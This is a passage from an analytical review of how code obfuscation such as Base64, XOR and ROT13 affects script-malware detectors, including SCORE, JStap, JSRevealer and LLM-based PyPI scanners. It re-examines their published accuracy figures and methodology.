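| BitDefender | Whole file, matched against signatures | 74.8% | 0% |
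| GAST | Syntax tree as a graph | 53.7% | 0.192% |
| SAST | Syntax tree as a sequence | 91.2% | 0.184% |
| UAST | Both forms of the tree | 92.4% | 0.185% |
| CodeBERT with XGBoost | Tokens | 93.7% | 0.192% |
| MalConv2 | Bytes | 94.4% | 0.188% |
| MalConv2 | SCORE's nodes and bytes | 95.0% | 0.180% |
| SCORE, graph version | Nodes and bytes | 97.9% | 0.185% |
| SCORE, sequential version | Nodes and bytes | 98.1% | 0.172% |

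The researchers report a true positive rate "up to 81% higher" than that of leading antivirus products. This figure is the 81-percentage-point gap between SCORE and ClamAV. SCORE's lead is 23 points over BitDefender and less than 4 over MalConv2, which does not use a syntax tree. Most of the malware in this test set is evidently recognisable from its bytes alone, without decoding. The researchers break down accuracy by encoding only for the sequential version of SCORE, so it is unclear whether SCORE's lead over MalConv2 comes from obfuscated scripts or plain ones.

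The false positive rate matters in such comparisons. GAST scores a randomly chosen malicious script higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.4% of the time, but it finds only about half of the malware when the threshold allows fewer than two false alarms per thousand harmless scripts.

The balanced test set also makes SCORE's alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. When half of all scripts are malicious, 99.8% of its alarms are correct. Suppose a company scans a million scripts and 1,000 are malicious. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, SCORE would catch 981 of them and raise about 1,700 false alarms, so only 36% of its alarms would be correct.

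### What the four labels cover

The preprint reports these results for test scripts with each kind of obfuscation. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts and accuracies. The intervals are exact 95% confidence intervals, which give the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with each result.

| Label | Test scripts | Share of test set | Accuracy | Errors | 95% interval |
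|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 3,349 | 44.7% | 98.38% | 54 | 97.9–98.8% |
| XOR | 5 | 0.07% | 100% | 0 | 48–100% |
| ROT13 | 6,937 | 92.5% | 98.94% | 73 | 98.7–99.2% |
| PowerShell encoded command | 17 | 0.2% | 70.58% | 5 | 44–90% |

The four counts add up to 10,308, well over the size of the test set, so many of the scripts have more than one label. At least 2,786 scripts must have both the Base64 and ROT13 labels.

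The ROT13 count is probably too high. Only 3,750 test scripts are malicious, so at least 3,187 of the scripts labeled as ROT13 are harmless. That is 85% of the harmless scripts in the test set, and so many popular GitHub projects and standard cloud installations are unlikely to use ROT13. Erdemir and colleagues call the samples "potentially obfuscated", which suggests that they applied the labels with an automatic search. ROT13 text consists of ordinary letters, so a loose search for it could match almost any script.

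Because the label covers nearly the whole test set, accuracy on the scripts with this label (98.94%) is almost the same as SCORE's overall accuracy (98.96% in the main results). The figure therefore provides hardly any evidence about ROT13. A useful test would need scripts known to contain ROT13 text, and the preprint does not identify any.

The Base64 label may also be too broad. The word "password" is valid Base64 because it has eight characters, all in the Base64 alphabet. Long function names and file paths can also pass a simple check. The 44.7% share is more believable than 92.5%, because programs often embed images, certificates and keys in Base64, but the share of scripts that contain encoded code could be much smaller.

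The labels do not distinguish string-level encoding from whole-script encoding. A readable 2,000-line program with one encoded icon counts as a Base64 script, and so does a one-line stub that decodes and runs an entire program. Nearly all the code is visible to SCORE in the first case, and almost none in the second. If most of the 3,349 scripts are of the first kind, SCORE could reach 98.38% accuracy overall and still perform poorly on the second kind.

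### Are Base64 scripts harder to classify?

SCORE misclassified 54 of the 3,349 Base64 scripts, or 1.6%. Comparing this with its error rate on the other 4,151 scripts requires the total number of errors, but the published results give different totals.

How much less accurate SCORE is on Base64 scripts depends on which of Erdemir and colleagues' results are used. In the main results, SCORE missed about 72 malicious scripts and raised about 6 false alarms, for a total of 78 errors. Subtracting the 54 errors on Base64 scripts leaves 24 on scripts without Base64, a rate of 0.6%, and the rate on Base64 scripts would be almost three times as high. The results by language show accuracy of 99.1% on 4,608 Bash scripts, 97.4% on 2,682 Python scripts and 96.7% on 208 Perl scripts, which implies about 117 errors. The same subtraction then leaves 63 errors on scripts without Base64, a rate of 1.5%, which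 is close to the rate on Base64 scripts.

Some figures may be averages over several runs or test samples. Even the antivirus products' detection rates do not correspond to whole numbers of scripts, as they would if they came from a single test set of 3,750. The ROT13 figure fits the lower total better. If SCORE had made 117 errors, 44 of them would fall on the 563 scripts without a ROT13 label, an error rate of 7.8%. This is possible but would need explaining.

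Even with a total of 78, a higher error rate on Base64 scripts would not show that Base64 makes scripts harder to classify. SCORE misses 1.91% of malicious scripts but flags only 0.17% of harmless ones, so any group with a large share of malware will have more errors. If *m* is the malicious share of a group and encoding makes no difference, the expected error rate is

*m* × 1.91% + (1 − *m*) × 0.17%

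The predicted error rate equals the observed 1.6% when *m*, the malicious share of the Base64 scripts, is about 83%. At that share, SCORE would have done as well on them as on comparable scripts without Base64. If only half were malicious, the formula predicts 35 errors, and the 54 observed would suggest that Base64 scripts are harder to classify. Erdemir and colleagues do not report the actual share.

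The same gap prevents anyone from calculating the false negative rate, which matters most to a defender. Suppose all 54 errors were missed malware. At the same 98.38% accuracy, SCORE would have missed 1.8% of the malicious Base64 scripts if there were 3,000 of them, and 18% if there were only 300.

### Five XOR scripts and 17 PowerShell commands

SCORE classified all five XOR scripts correctly, but five scripts are weak evidence of its accuracy on XOR scripts in general. The lower end of the 95% interval is 48%, because a detector with that accuracy would still classify all five correctly 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵).

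The PowerShell sample is also small, but its result is more informative because it is so far from SCORE's usual accuracy. SCORE classified 12 of the 17 scripts correctly, and the interval of 44–90%, though wide, excludes anything near 98%. Even if all 17 scripts were malicious and SCORE missed such scripts at its usual rate of 1.91%, five or more errors would occur in fewer than one in 50,000 samples of this size. That calculation assumes the scripts are independent. If the five misclassified scripts were near-copies from one attack, they would amount to a single failure.

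The most likely reason for the poor result is a lack of examples. SCORE was trained on Python, Perl and Bash scripts, which rarely contain PowerShell commands. If these commands were as common in the training set as in the test set, the training set contained about 170 of them among 75,000 scripts. The encoding may also contribute, since PowerShell's two-byte format produces different character patterns from ordinary Base64. The published figures are not enough to separate these causes or to determine whether the five errors were misses or false alarms.

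A later, shorter version of the paper keeps the Base64 and XOR rows but drops the ROT13 and PowerShell rows without giving a reason. In it, Erdemir and colleagues conclude that SCORE accurately detects such obfuscation "even without decoding, demonstrating model resilience". The ROT13 figure meant little, but the PowerShell figure was the only clear sign of weakness. The XOR result remains, though it rests on fewer than a third as many scripts as the PowerShell result. The later version also omits the preprint's discussion of SCORE's limits on fully packed scripts.

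### What the errors suggest

Erdemir and colleagues attribute most of the malware that SCORE missed to its input limits rather than to encoding. The two causes are hard to separate because Base64 makes text a third longer, so encoding an early part of a script can push later code past the byte limit. The researchers do not report how many of the missed scripts were obfuscated, which would help show whether encoding played a part.

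The false alarms on long runs of numbers and non-English text are more informative, because such text resembles obfuscated or encrypted code. SCORE has apparently learned to treat text that looks obfuscated as evidence of malice, which is at least part of the shortcut described earlier. This would raise accuracy on a test set in which obfuscation and malice often go together, but it would cause false alarms where honest developers obfuscate their code. The evidence is weak, because a false positive rate of 0.17% corresponds to only about six scripts in the test set.

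SCORE was also tested on larger sets of scripts. It had a false positive rate of 0.05% on the harmless Python scripts left over from the original collection. It flagged 8.9% of the Python scripts and 5.1% of the Bash scripts in a set from VirusTotal that no antivirus product had flagged. Erdemir and colleagues point out that some of these could be malware that the products had missed. That is plausible, but people often upload files to VirusTotal because they look suspicious, and harmless files of that kind may be obfuscated more often than popular GitHub code. Analysts would have to inspect a sample of the flagged scripts to estimate how many were false alarms.

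The results on leftover Bash and Perl scripts, 99.9% and 99.1%, are harder to interpret. According to the published counts, the balanced set of 90,000 already includes all 27,658 harmless Bash scripts and all 1,250 harmless Perl scripts in the collection, so no harmless scripts in either language should be left over. Either the counts are wrong, the leftover set contains scripts from another source, or some of these scripts were in SCORE's training data.

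### Related scripts in training and test sets

Attackers often reuse a script with small changes. If one version is in the training set and another is in the test set, a detector can classify the second correctly by recognising its similarity to the first. This may work even on encoded scripts, because code that starts the same way also starts with the same characters after encoding with the same method and key. A detector could therefore achieve high accuracy on encoded scripts by memorising particular campaigns.

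Erdemir and colleagues sampled their scripts at random and do not mention removing near-duplicates before the split. They used fuzzy hashing, which gives similar files similar fingerprints, only to group honeypot scripts for labelling. The random split also mixes scripts from different years, so SCORE could have trained on later variants of an attack and been tested on earlier ones. A test is harder when the detector trains only on earlier files, as the waves of malware that JaSt missed illustrate.

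Bundlore, a family of adware (software that shows unwanted advertisements), accounts for 793 of the 1,640 malicious test scripts with a named family, or 48%, and for 21% of all malicious test scripts. SCORE caught 791 of the 793, but Bundlore alone does not account for the main result. Across all malware families, SCORE missed 60 of 3,750 malicious scripts, or 1.6%, and without Bundlore the miss rate would be 2.0%. These rates come from the counts for each family, which add up to somewhat fewer misses than the 72 in the main results.

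The other families provide better evidence that related scripts help. The following groups combine the published counts:

| Malicious test scripts | Scripts | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named families with at least 10 test scripts | 1,554 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Named families with fewer than 10 test scripts | 86 | 8 | 9.3% |
| On VirusTotal, but without a family name | 857 | 15 | 1.8% |
| Not on VirusTotal, labelled by hand | 1,167 | 25 | 2.1% |
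| On VirusTotal, where products considered them harmless | 86 | 7 | 8.1% |

Because the split was random, a family with many test scripts probably has about ten times as many in the training set. SCORE missed almost no scripts from these large families but nearly one in ten from the small ones. It missed all six scripts from the four smallest families, which have one or two test scripts each. The small families have only 86 test scripts in total, and rare families may be harder for other reasons, such as their language or length. Still, SCORE would likely show this pattern if it relied partly on having seen closely related scripts in training.

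It also affects the figures for obfuscation. If a few large families account for most of the malicious Base64 scripts, then 98.38% is mainly SCORE's accuracy on known families that use Base64. An unfamiliar attack with the same encoding could be much harder to detect. Removing near-duplicates, or keeping each family entirely in either the training set or the test set, would show how much harder.

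### Two detectors for PowerShell

SCORE's weakest result was on PowerShell, a language it was not trained on. Other researchers have built detectors specifically for PowerShell that also work without de-obfuscation, including AST2Vec (2023). Its developers avoided de-obfuscation because most tools could not recover scripts precisely as new obfuscation techniques appeared.

AST2Vec uses a script's syntax tree to find the parts that are obfuscated. It splits the tree into subtrees rooted at six types of node that its developers defined as relevant to recovering code, and converts each subtree into a vector that reflects both its structure and its words. A bidirectional network then combines the vectors in order, so that the context of each statement can affect the verdict. In its developers' experiments, AST2Vec outperformed existing detectors.

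This design has an advantage over a single list of nodes for the whole script. An obfuscated expression can add dozens of nodes, and splitting the tree keeps them together and separate from the readable statements around them. But locating an obfuscated part does not decode it, and if an author encodes the whole script, only a stub is left to split.

Varlioglu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting PowerShell-based Fileless Cryptojacking Attacks Using Machine Learning*, used PowerShell's built-in parser to convert each script into a syntax tree, paired every command and parameter with its node type, and gave the resulting text to CodeBERT. They continued training CodeBERT itself on labelled PowerShell scripts, whereas Erdemir and colleagues passed its output to a separate classifier. They left out de-obfuscation to save computing time.

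The dataset combined 500 newly collected cryptojacking scripts, including some from the Purple Fox, Lemon Duck and Tor2Mine families, with an existing collection of 1,770 malicious and 4,819 harmless PowerShell scripts. The experiments used 2,000 malicious and 2,000 harmless scripts. Between 230 and 500 of the malicious scripts were cryptojacking scripts, since the existing collection supplied at most 1,770. The results therefore mostly concern malicious PowerShell in general.

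The researchers tested CodeBERT with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the scripts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They had no separate test set for a final check, so any settings that they adjusted to improve these results would make them look somewhat too good. The researchers also trained two versions of an LSTM on the same kind of data:

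| Model | Accuracy | Precision | True positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without trees | 90.1% | 94.5% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| LSTM with trees | 93.3% | 98.5% | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| Bidirectional LSTM with trees | 95.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| CodeBERT without trees | 96.2% | 96.1% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| CodeBERT with trees | 96.2% | 96.1% | 96.6% | 96.3% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. F1 combines precision *P* and the true positive rate *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

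Varlioglu and colleagues conclude that syntax trees improve CodeBERT, because the true positive rate is three points higher with them. But the row without trees is inconsistent, since a precision of 96.1% and a true positive rate of 93.6% give an F1 of 94.8%, not the reported 96.3%. The other three figures are the same in both rows, so one of the rows may contain a copying error. If the true positive rate without trees is wrong, the trees may have made no difference. The F1 values for the two ordinary LSTM rows do not match their precision and true positive rates either.

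The figures for CodeBERT with trees are consistent with each other, and imply that it missed 3.4% of the malicious scripts and flagged about 3.9% of the harmless ones. Its true positive rate of 96.6% is close to SCORE's 98.1%, but its false positive rate is more than 20 times as high. The two detectors worked on different languages and collections, and CodeBERT with trees, the PowerShell detector, trained on only 3,200 scripts in each round. At SCORE's false positive rate, it would probably find less malware than it did in this test.

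The models also differ in what they can learn from an encoded string. The LSTMs have a vocabulary of the 6,000 most frequent words, out of about 250,000, and replace every other word with the same placeholder. An encoded block that occurs in only one script would almost certainly become this placeholder, whatever its length or content. CodeBERT splits the block into fragments in its vocabulary, so it can learn from recurring pieces, but a long block could use up most of its 400-token limit. Varlioglu and colleagues do not report how many of their scripts were obfuscated or how the models performed on those scripts, so their true positive rate of 96.6% is an average over an unknown mixture of plain and encoded malware.

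## Experiments that obfuscate the same scripts and test again

The most direct way to measure how obfuscation affects a detector is to test it on each script before and after one known transformation, as Xu and colleagues did in their antivirus experiment. This isolates the effect of the transformation, whereas SCORE's accuracy on scripts that were already obfuscated does not.

Ren, Qiang and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind on JavaScript in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation* (2023). They found that obfuscation can make a detector miss malware, flag harmless code, or both, and that a detector may learn to recognise obfuscation instead of malicious code.

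### Six transformations of the same files

The researchers started with about 42,600 malicious and 215,000 harmless JavaScript files from 2015 to 2017. They applied six transformations to every file and kept 21,000 of each kind on which all six worked.

"Data obfuscation" is the transformation closest to string-level encoding. It gives variables meaningless names, gathers the script's strings in one list and encodes them, for example in Base64. Control-flow flattening scrambles the visible order of the code, and dead code injection adds code that has no effect. Debug protection makes a script hard to run in a debugger, while self-defending code stops working if someone reformats it. Minification removes spaces and shortens code so that web pages load faster.

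Ren and colleagues trained each detector on 20,000 original files. They then tested it on 5,000 files, half of them malicious, in their original form and after each transformation. Besides JaSt, they tested CUJO, which uses short sequences of tokens; ZOZZLE, which combines the text of tree nodes with their position; and JStap, a successor to JaSt that follows how control and data move through a program. They also tested CodeBERT and two similar networks, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, by passing the networks' output to a random forest.

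| Detector | Missed malware, original files | Missed malware, data obfuscation | False positives, original files | False positives, data obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUJO | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% | 100% |
| ZOZZLE | 0.6% | 11.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| JaSt | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 34.5% |
| JStap | 0.5% | 20.3% | 0% | 1.7% |
| CodeBERT | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 98.2% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.1% | 0% | 0.3% | 99.2% |
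| UniXcoder | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 96.8% |

All but CUJO were almost perfect on the original files. After data obfuscation, CUJO and the three networks flagged nearly every file, so their verdicts were almost useless. ZOZZLE and JStap rarely flagged harmless files but missed much more malware.

CodeBERT missed only 0.1% of the obfuscated malware, but it also flagged 98.2% of the obfuscated harmless files. A test that used only malware would have missed these false alarms and made the detector look highly resistant to obfuscation. A higher threshold might have removed some of the false alarms, but the published results cover only one threshold for each detector.

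JaSt ignores names and the contents of strings, so neither the new variable names nor the Base64 characters can have changed its input. Its false positive rate must have risen because of the code that data obfuscation adds, such as the list of strings and the calls that look them up. This confirms that heavy string-level encoding can change a syntax tree enough to mislead a detector that does not use the encoded text.

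### What the original files contain

Some of the table's "original" files were already obfuscated. Ren and colleagues call the original files unobfuscated but acknowledge that they could not tell which ones were already obfuscated. In a companion paper on the same collection, they state that most of the malicious files were obfuscated. The detectors may therefore have learned from the start that obfuscated code tends to be malicious. Ren and colleagues give this explanation for CUJO's false alarms, and it would also fit those of JaSt and CodeBERT.

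JStap made the opposite error. Ren and colleagues suggest that obfuscation adds so many new code patterns that they mask the malicious ones. On this account, CUJO treats the added patterns as signs of malware, whereas JStap misses the patterns it was trained to detect.

Data obfuscation and dead code injection had almost the same effect on every detector. JaSt's false positive rate was 34.5% after data obfuscation and 34.2% after dead code injection, and CodeBERT's was 98.2% and 98.4%. The two settings probably make many of the same changes, so the six transformations provide fewer than six independent tests. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of Base64 from that of renaming variables, except in a detector like JaSt that ignores names.

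Ren and colleagues kept ZOZZLE's features but replaced its random forest with four other algorithms, and none performed better overall. With Bernoulli naive Bayes, data obfuscation raised the false positive rate from 0.8% to 36.6% and lowered the miss rate from 32.9% to 20.6%. Whether obfuscation increases false positives or misses therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the features, although the researchers conclude that it affects all five algorithms in the same way.

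CodeBERT's results may not apply to every detector that uses it, because the researchers used its output without training CodeBERT itself on malware. The cryptojacking detector described earlier includes such training, and no comparable test shows how these transformations would affect it.

### When only one class is obfuscated in training

To find out whether detectors learn obfuscation as a shortcut, Ren and colleagues trained them on deliberately biased data. In one version, they obfuscated all the malicious training files and none of the harmless ones. They then tested each detector on all four combinations, using the same transformation as in training, and averaged the results over the six transformations:

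| Detector | Original harmless files, correct | Obfuscated harmless files, correct | Original malware, correct | Obfuscated malware, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUJO | 88.2% | 14.3% | 82.6% | 100% |
| ZOZZLE | 99.6% | 19.8% | 55.4% | 100% |
| JaSt | 100% | 16.7% | 23.6% | 100% |
| JStap | 100% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 100% |

JStap was perfect on the combinations it had trained on, but it flagged 81.4% of the obfuscated harmless files and missed 86.0% of the original malware. A detector that had learned only to recognize obfuscation would have got every file in those two groups wrong, and JStap came fairly close to that. ZOZZLE and CUJO still caught more than half of the original malware, so they had learned something besides obfuscation.

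When the researchers instead obfuscated only the harmless training files, the errors reversed, and JStap correctly classified 100% of the original malware but only 14.3% of the obfuscated malware. This is strong evidence for the shortcut, because the files and the detector's design stayed the same and only the training bias changed.

The result also explains how a detector can have excellent published accuracy and still fail after a simple transformation. In an ordinary evaluation, researchers split one collection at random, so the test files have the same bias as the training files. If every malicious file in the collection were obfuscated and every harmless one were not, JStap would score 100%. On files that break the pattern, its average accuracy is (18.6% + 14.0%)/2, or 16.3%. If a share *r* of the test files fits the pattern and the exceptions are half harmless and half malicious, its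 overall accuracy is

*r* × 100% + (1 − *r*) × 16.3%

With *r* at 95%, this gives an accuracy of 95.8%, even though the detector gets five out of six exceptions wrong. Real collections are less extreme than this experiment, and a detector can learn from the exceptions in its training data. But the calculation shows why a single accuracy figure cannot rule out the shortcut.

The same problem seems to occur in practice. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compares 11 tools for checking packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. It reports that the learned tools became much worse because attackers no longer needed obfuscation and their code came to resemble harmless code. That matches JStap's failure on original malware, although attacks also change over time in other ways.

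*CASHEWS* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a language model flagged a harmless npm package because it contained a Base64 string of ordinary bundled code. The paper also cites a finding that models consistently flagged an obfuscated string that only printed "Hello, World!" when run. These individual examples do not show how often such false alarms occur.

### Training on obfuscated files

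Adding obfuscated files to a detector's training data works well when the files it later classifies are obfuscated in the same way. After Ren and colleagues trained JStap on files with data obfuscation, it missed 0.7% of malware with data obfuscation and flagged 0.7% of the harmless files. Retraining also reduced JaSt's false positive rate on such files from 34.5% to 1.5%. CUJO's fell from 100% to 7.3%, but the share of malware with data obfuscation that it missed rose from zero to 20.9%.

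These results show that files still contain some usable information about the label after data obfuscation, but a detector trained on other files has not learned to use it.

The remedy failed when detectors were trained on one transformation and tested on another. Across all 30 such combinations, the error rates were on average about as high as those of detectors trained only on original files.

A detector with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose harmless files score about 2 and malicious files about 8, so training sets the threshold at 5. A transformation that adds 10 to every score moves harmless files to 12 and malicious ones to 18, and the detector flags them all. Retraining moves the threshold to 15 and restores perfect accuracy. If another transformation adds only 3 to the original scores, harmless files score 5 and malicious ones 11, and the retrained detector misses all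 the malware. The classes are still 6 points apart, but the new threshold fits only the transformation used in retraining.

Ren and colleagues looked for this kind of shift in JStap's features. They averaged the feature vectors of each group of files and measured the distances between the averages. After obfuscation, the averages for harmless and malicious files were closer together than before. They were also closer to each other than the averages for obfuscated files were to those for original files.

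They also compared JStap's ten most important features before and after retraining on data obfuscation and found none in common. For the original files, the top feature was a sequence of node types that often appears when code uses part of an object. For the obfuscated files, it was a sequence that usually appears when code defines an object. Both operations are routine in harmless programs.

The researchers conclude that the detectors pick up shallow differences between two sets of files rather than what makes code malicious. The evidence supports this conclusion but does not prove it. Obfuscation changes the syntax tree, so even a detector that had learned genuine signs of malice would need new features if it used the tree. A random forest can also choose quite different features when many carry similar information.

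The malicious and harmless files could also differ superficially because they came from different sources. About 93% of the malicious files came from one collection, while the harmless files came from a research dataset and popular websites. Coding habits common to one source might survive obfuscation and let a retrained detector separate the classes without learning anything about malice. Testing the retrained detectors on malware from a different source would show how much of their recovery depends on such differences.

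*When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani and colleagues, 2020) reached similar conclusions about packed Windows programs. It found that packing preserves some information that helps a classifier tell malicious programs from harmless ones, but that this information does not necessarily reflect what a program does. The classifiers also failed to generalise to packers missing from the training data. Scripts and executables give a detector very different input, so the agreement suggests that the problem comes from learning from transformed files in general, rather than from any particular kind of syntax tree.

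### Antivirus products on the same files

Ren and colleagues also submitted 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless files to VirusTotal, along with their transformed versions. They counted results for the 1,462 malicious files that uploaded successfully and chose eight products that had detected nearly all the originals. The eight include both signature-based and machine-learning products.

| Version of the malware | Average share missed |
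|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% |
| Minification | 34.2% |
| Data obfuscation | 40.4% |
| Dead code injection | 40.4% |
| Self-defending | 43.2% |
| Control-flow flattening | 48.2% |
| Debug protection | 50.5% |

Even minification, which many websites use to load faster, made the products miss a third of the malware. The original miss rate is low partly because the researchers chose products that did well on these files. The files were also several years old, so vendors had had time to add signatures.

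After data obfuscation, seven of the eight products detected between 875 and 880 files, which suggests that several share signatures or scanning software. Their results are therefore probably not independent. Still, they agree with the older antivirus experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which superficial changes hid many known samples.

Unlike CUJO and CodeBERT, the commercial scanners raised almost no false alarms on the transformed harmless files, except on those with self-defending code, where four detectors on VirusTotal flagged more than 13% of the files. The transformations therefore mainly caused commercial scanners to miss malware.

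### A detector built to resist obfuscation

The same research group, Ren, Qiang and colleagues, then designed *JSRevealer*, a detector with features that obfuscation should disturb less. They start from a syntax tree and add links between statements that use the same variable. They cut this enlarged tree into short paths and train a network to convert each path into 300 numbers. After removing unusual paths, they sort the rest into 21 clusters of similar paths, 11 from harmless files and 10 from malicious ones. A random forest then classifies a script by how strongly each cluster is represented in it.

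The idea is that a cluster can represent a type of behaviour, which may stay recognisable when the exact code changes. JSRevealer does not decode strings or run the script. The researchers trained it on original files and tested it on files from four obfuscation tools:

| Obfuscator | JaSt, accuracy | JStap, accuracy | JSRevealer, accuracy | JSRevealer, missed malware | JSRevealer, false positives |
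|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| JavaScript-Obfuscator | 80.9% | 70.4% | 86.7% | 5.6% | 22.2% |
| Jfogs | 59.4% | 54.1% | 83.3% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| JSObfu | 67.1% | 75.6% | 73.6% | 23.1% | 30.2% |
| Jshaman | 88.0% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 3.9% | 7.8% |

JSRevealer's average F1 over the four obfuscators was 84.8%, compared with 66.1% for JaSt and 61.9% for JStap. It avoided the worst failures, such as JStap's 54.1% accuracy on Jfogs, which is little better than guessing. But JStap was more accurate than JSRevealer on two of the four obfuscators, including Jshaman, whose basic version is a mild test because it mainly renames variables.

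JSRevealer did worst on scripts obfuscated with JSObfu, which randomises code and removes recognisable strings. The detector missed nearly a quarter of the malicious scripts and flagged almost a third of the harmless ones. Averaged over the four obfuscation tools, its false positive rate was 16.2%, more than 50 times its rate on the original files. That rate would be far too high for a company that scans thousands of harmless scripts a day.

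The researchers used obfuscated files from the same four tools to choose the number of clusters, which could have inflated the results. The effect was probably small, because the average F1 ranged only from 84.1% to 86.9% across the 70 combinations tried, and the final figure of 84.8% is near the bottom of that range. A test on a fifth, unfamiliar obfuscator would give a better estimate of how well JSRevealer works in practice.

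The experiment also shows that whether a detector produces more false positives or more misses can depend on the obfuscation tool. JaSt's false positive rate rose by 37.8 percentage points with JavaScript-Obfuscator, while its miss rate rose by 79.8 points with Jfogs. A single adjustment to JaSt's threshold could not correct both.

### Language models and obfuscated Python packages

Two detectors from 2026 use large language models to describe what code does before judging it. Both check packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents IntelGuard, which finds calls that access sensitive resources, such as files or the network, and traces back through the code that leads to each call. A language model summarises this code, and IntelGuard looks for similar cases in a collection built from security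 companies' reports. The model then uses those cases and the experts' reasoning to judge the code.

IntelGuard ranks the cases by an equal mix of two similarity scores:

similarity = 0.5 × code similarity + 0.5 × behaviour similarity

In one example, a random variable name reduced the code similarity to 0.42, but the behaviour similarity remained at 0.93 because the summary barely changed. The combined score was therefore about 0.68. Behaviour similarity would help much less if encoding hid the operation itself, because the model would have to decode the text before describing it.

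*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PyGuard, a related system that reduces code to a sequence of actions. For example, a harmless installer might read a setting, start a program and read its output. PyGuard compares these sequences with 304 patterns that its developers extracted from malicious and harmless packages, and uses a language model to decide unclear cases. It also uses a model to undo some kinds of obfuscation, such as disguised imports, before describing the actions, so it is partly a de-obfuscation tool.

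Both papers include tests on obfuscated packages and comparisons with other tools. SAP's random forest uses statistics such as the entropy of names. MalGuard is another learned detector, GuardDog uses hand-written rules, and SocketAI relies on language models. Most of these rates come from the published precision and true positive rates:

| Detector | Missed malware, before | Missed malware, obfuscated | False positives, before | False positives, obfuscated |
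|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| PyGuard | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| SAP, random forest | 20.7% | 53.1% | 1.4% | 14.9% |
| MalGuard, support vector machine | 10.4% | 28.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| GuardDog | 17.8% | 21.2% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| SocketAI | 12.9% | 12.6% | 6.5% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 1.6% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 62.5% |

IntelGuard and PyGuard, the two new systems, lost less accuracy than the older learned detectors. IntelGuard's accuracy fell 2.5 points, from 99.0% to 96.5%, and PyGuard's fell about 1.2 points, while that of SAP's random forest fell 23 points, from 88.95% to 65.78%. But accuracy understates the practical harm, since IntelGuard's false positive rate rose almost ninefold and PyGuard's about 30-fold. In a public library where nearly all packages are harmless, this increase would matter more than the small change in missed malware.

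The language models did much worse without the added knowledge. GPT-4.1 flagged 637 of 1,019 obfuscated harmless packages. In the IntelGuard tests, GPT-4o flagged a similar share, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini missed about 85% of the obfuscated malware. Guo and colleagues found that the models often treated random names alone as a sign of malice. General-purpose language models can evidently use obfuscation as a shortcut too, although newer models have since replaced those tested.

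### What the Python obfuscator changes

Both papers describe the obfuscated packages as having renamed variables, flattened control flow and encoded strings. The researchers produced them with a public tool, Intensio-Obfuscator. The tool's description on PyPI, *Intensio-Obfuscator*, lists random names, hexadecimal characters, deleted comments and added filler code. It does not mention Base64 or control-flow flattening, and it describes the tool as weak when used alone.

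It is unclear from the description whether the hexadecimal step applies to names or to the whole file, and neither paper specifies the settings. Both explain their results mainly in terms of names. The IntelGuard paper attributes SAP's losses to random 32-character names, which raised the entropy of names from 2.8 to 4.9 bits, close to the maximum of 5 for a string of that length. It also recommends examining string contents in obfuscated code, which would be poor advice if encoding had hidden them. The tests are therefore best read as evidence about renaming, though the strings may also have been encoded.

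These comparisons do not strictly use the same packages before and after obfuscation either. IntelGuard's ordinary test set has 2,000 packages and its obfuscated set has 2,060, so at least some packages differ. PyGuard's developers obfuscated fewer than half of the packages in their test set and compared accuracy on those with accuracy on the full set. Part of each change may therefore come from the choice of packages. Bandit4Mal, a rule-based tool, found more malware in the obfuscated set and raised fewer false alarms, which is hard to explain by obfuscation alone.

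The two papers' results are also not independent. The papers share several researchers, and each of six comparison tools has the same true positive rate, to two decimal places, on both obfuscated sets, so the sets must contain largely the same malicious packages.

### Base64 and XOR tested separately

Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) come closer to isolating individual encodings in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*. They took 336 harmless JavaScript programs, inserted an internet address into each and produced 12 transformed versions. They asked five language models whether the program contained such an address and, if so, what it was. This tests whether a model can use encoded text at all, though not whether it can judge if a script is malicious.

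All five models found the address when it was in plain text. After Base64 encoding, four still found it every time, and the fifth missed it in 1% of cases. XOR and AES each reduced detection almost to zero, even though the XOR program contained both the key and the code to decode the address.

The address 192.0.2.1, reserved for documentation, illustrates the difference. In Base64 it becomes "MTkyLjAuMi4x", and a model may already have learned common pieces such as "MTky" for "192". With XOR and the key 0x2A, it becomes the numbers 27, 19, 24, 4, 26, 4, 24, 4, 27. To recover the address, a model has to find the key and apply it to each of the nine numbers.

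Morales and colleagues asked for only a short structured answer, which left the models little room to work through the calculation. They tested models that were old by 2026 standards, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. The results are therefore weak evidence about newer models, particularly those that can reason at length or run code.

The Base64 result also needs qualifying, because it counts every "yes" answer, even when the address was wrong. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reported finding an address, the address was wrong about 12% of the time, and was usually the same invented one. The number of "yes" answers was almost exactly what it would have been if the model had found every address in the plain version and the first four transformations, and none in the later ones. Some of its apparent successes on those five versions must therefore have been wrong.

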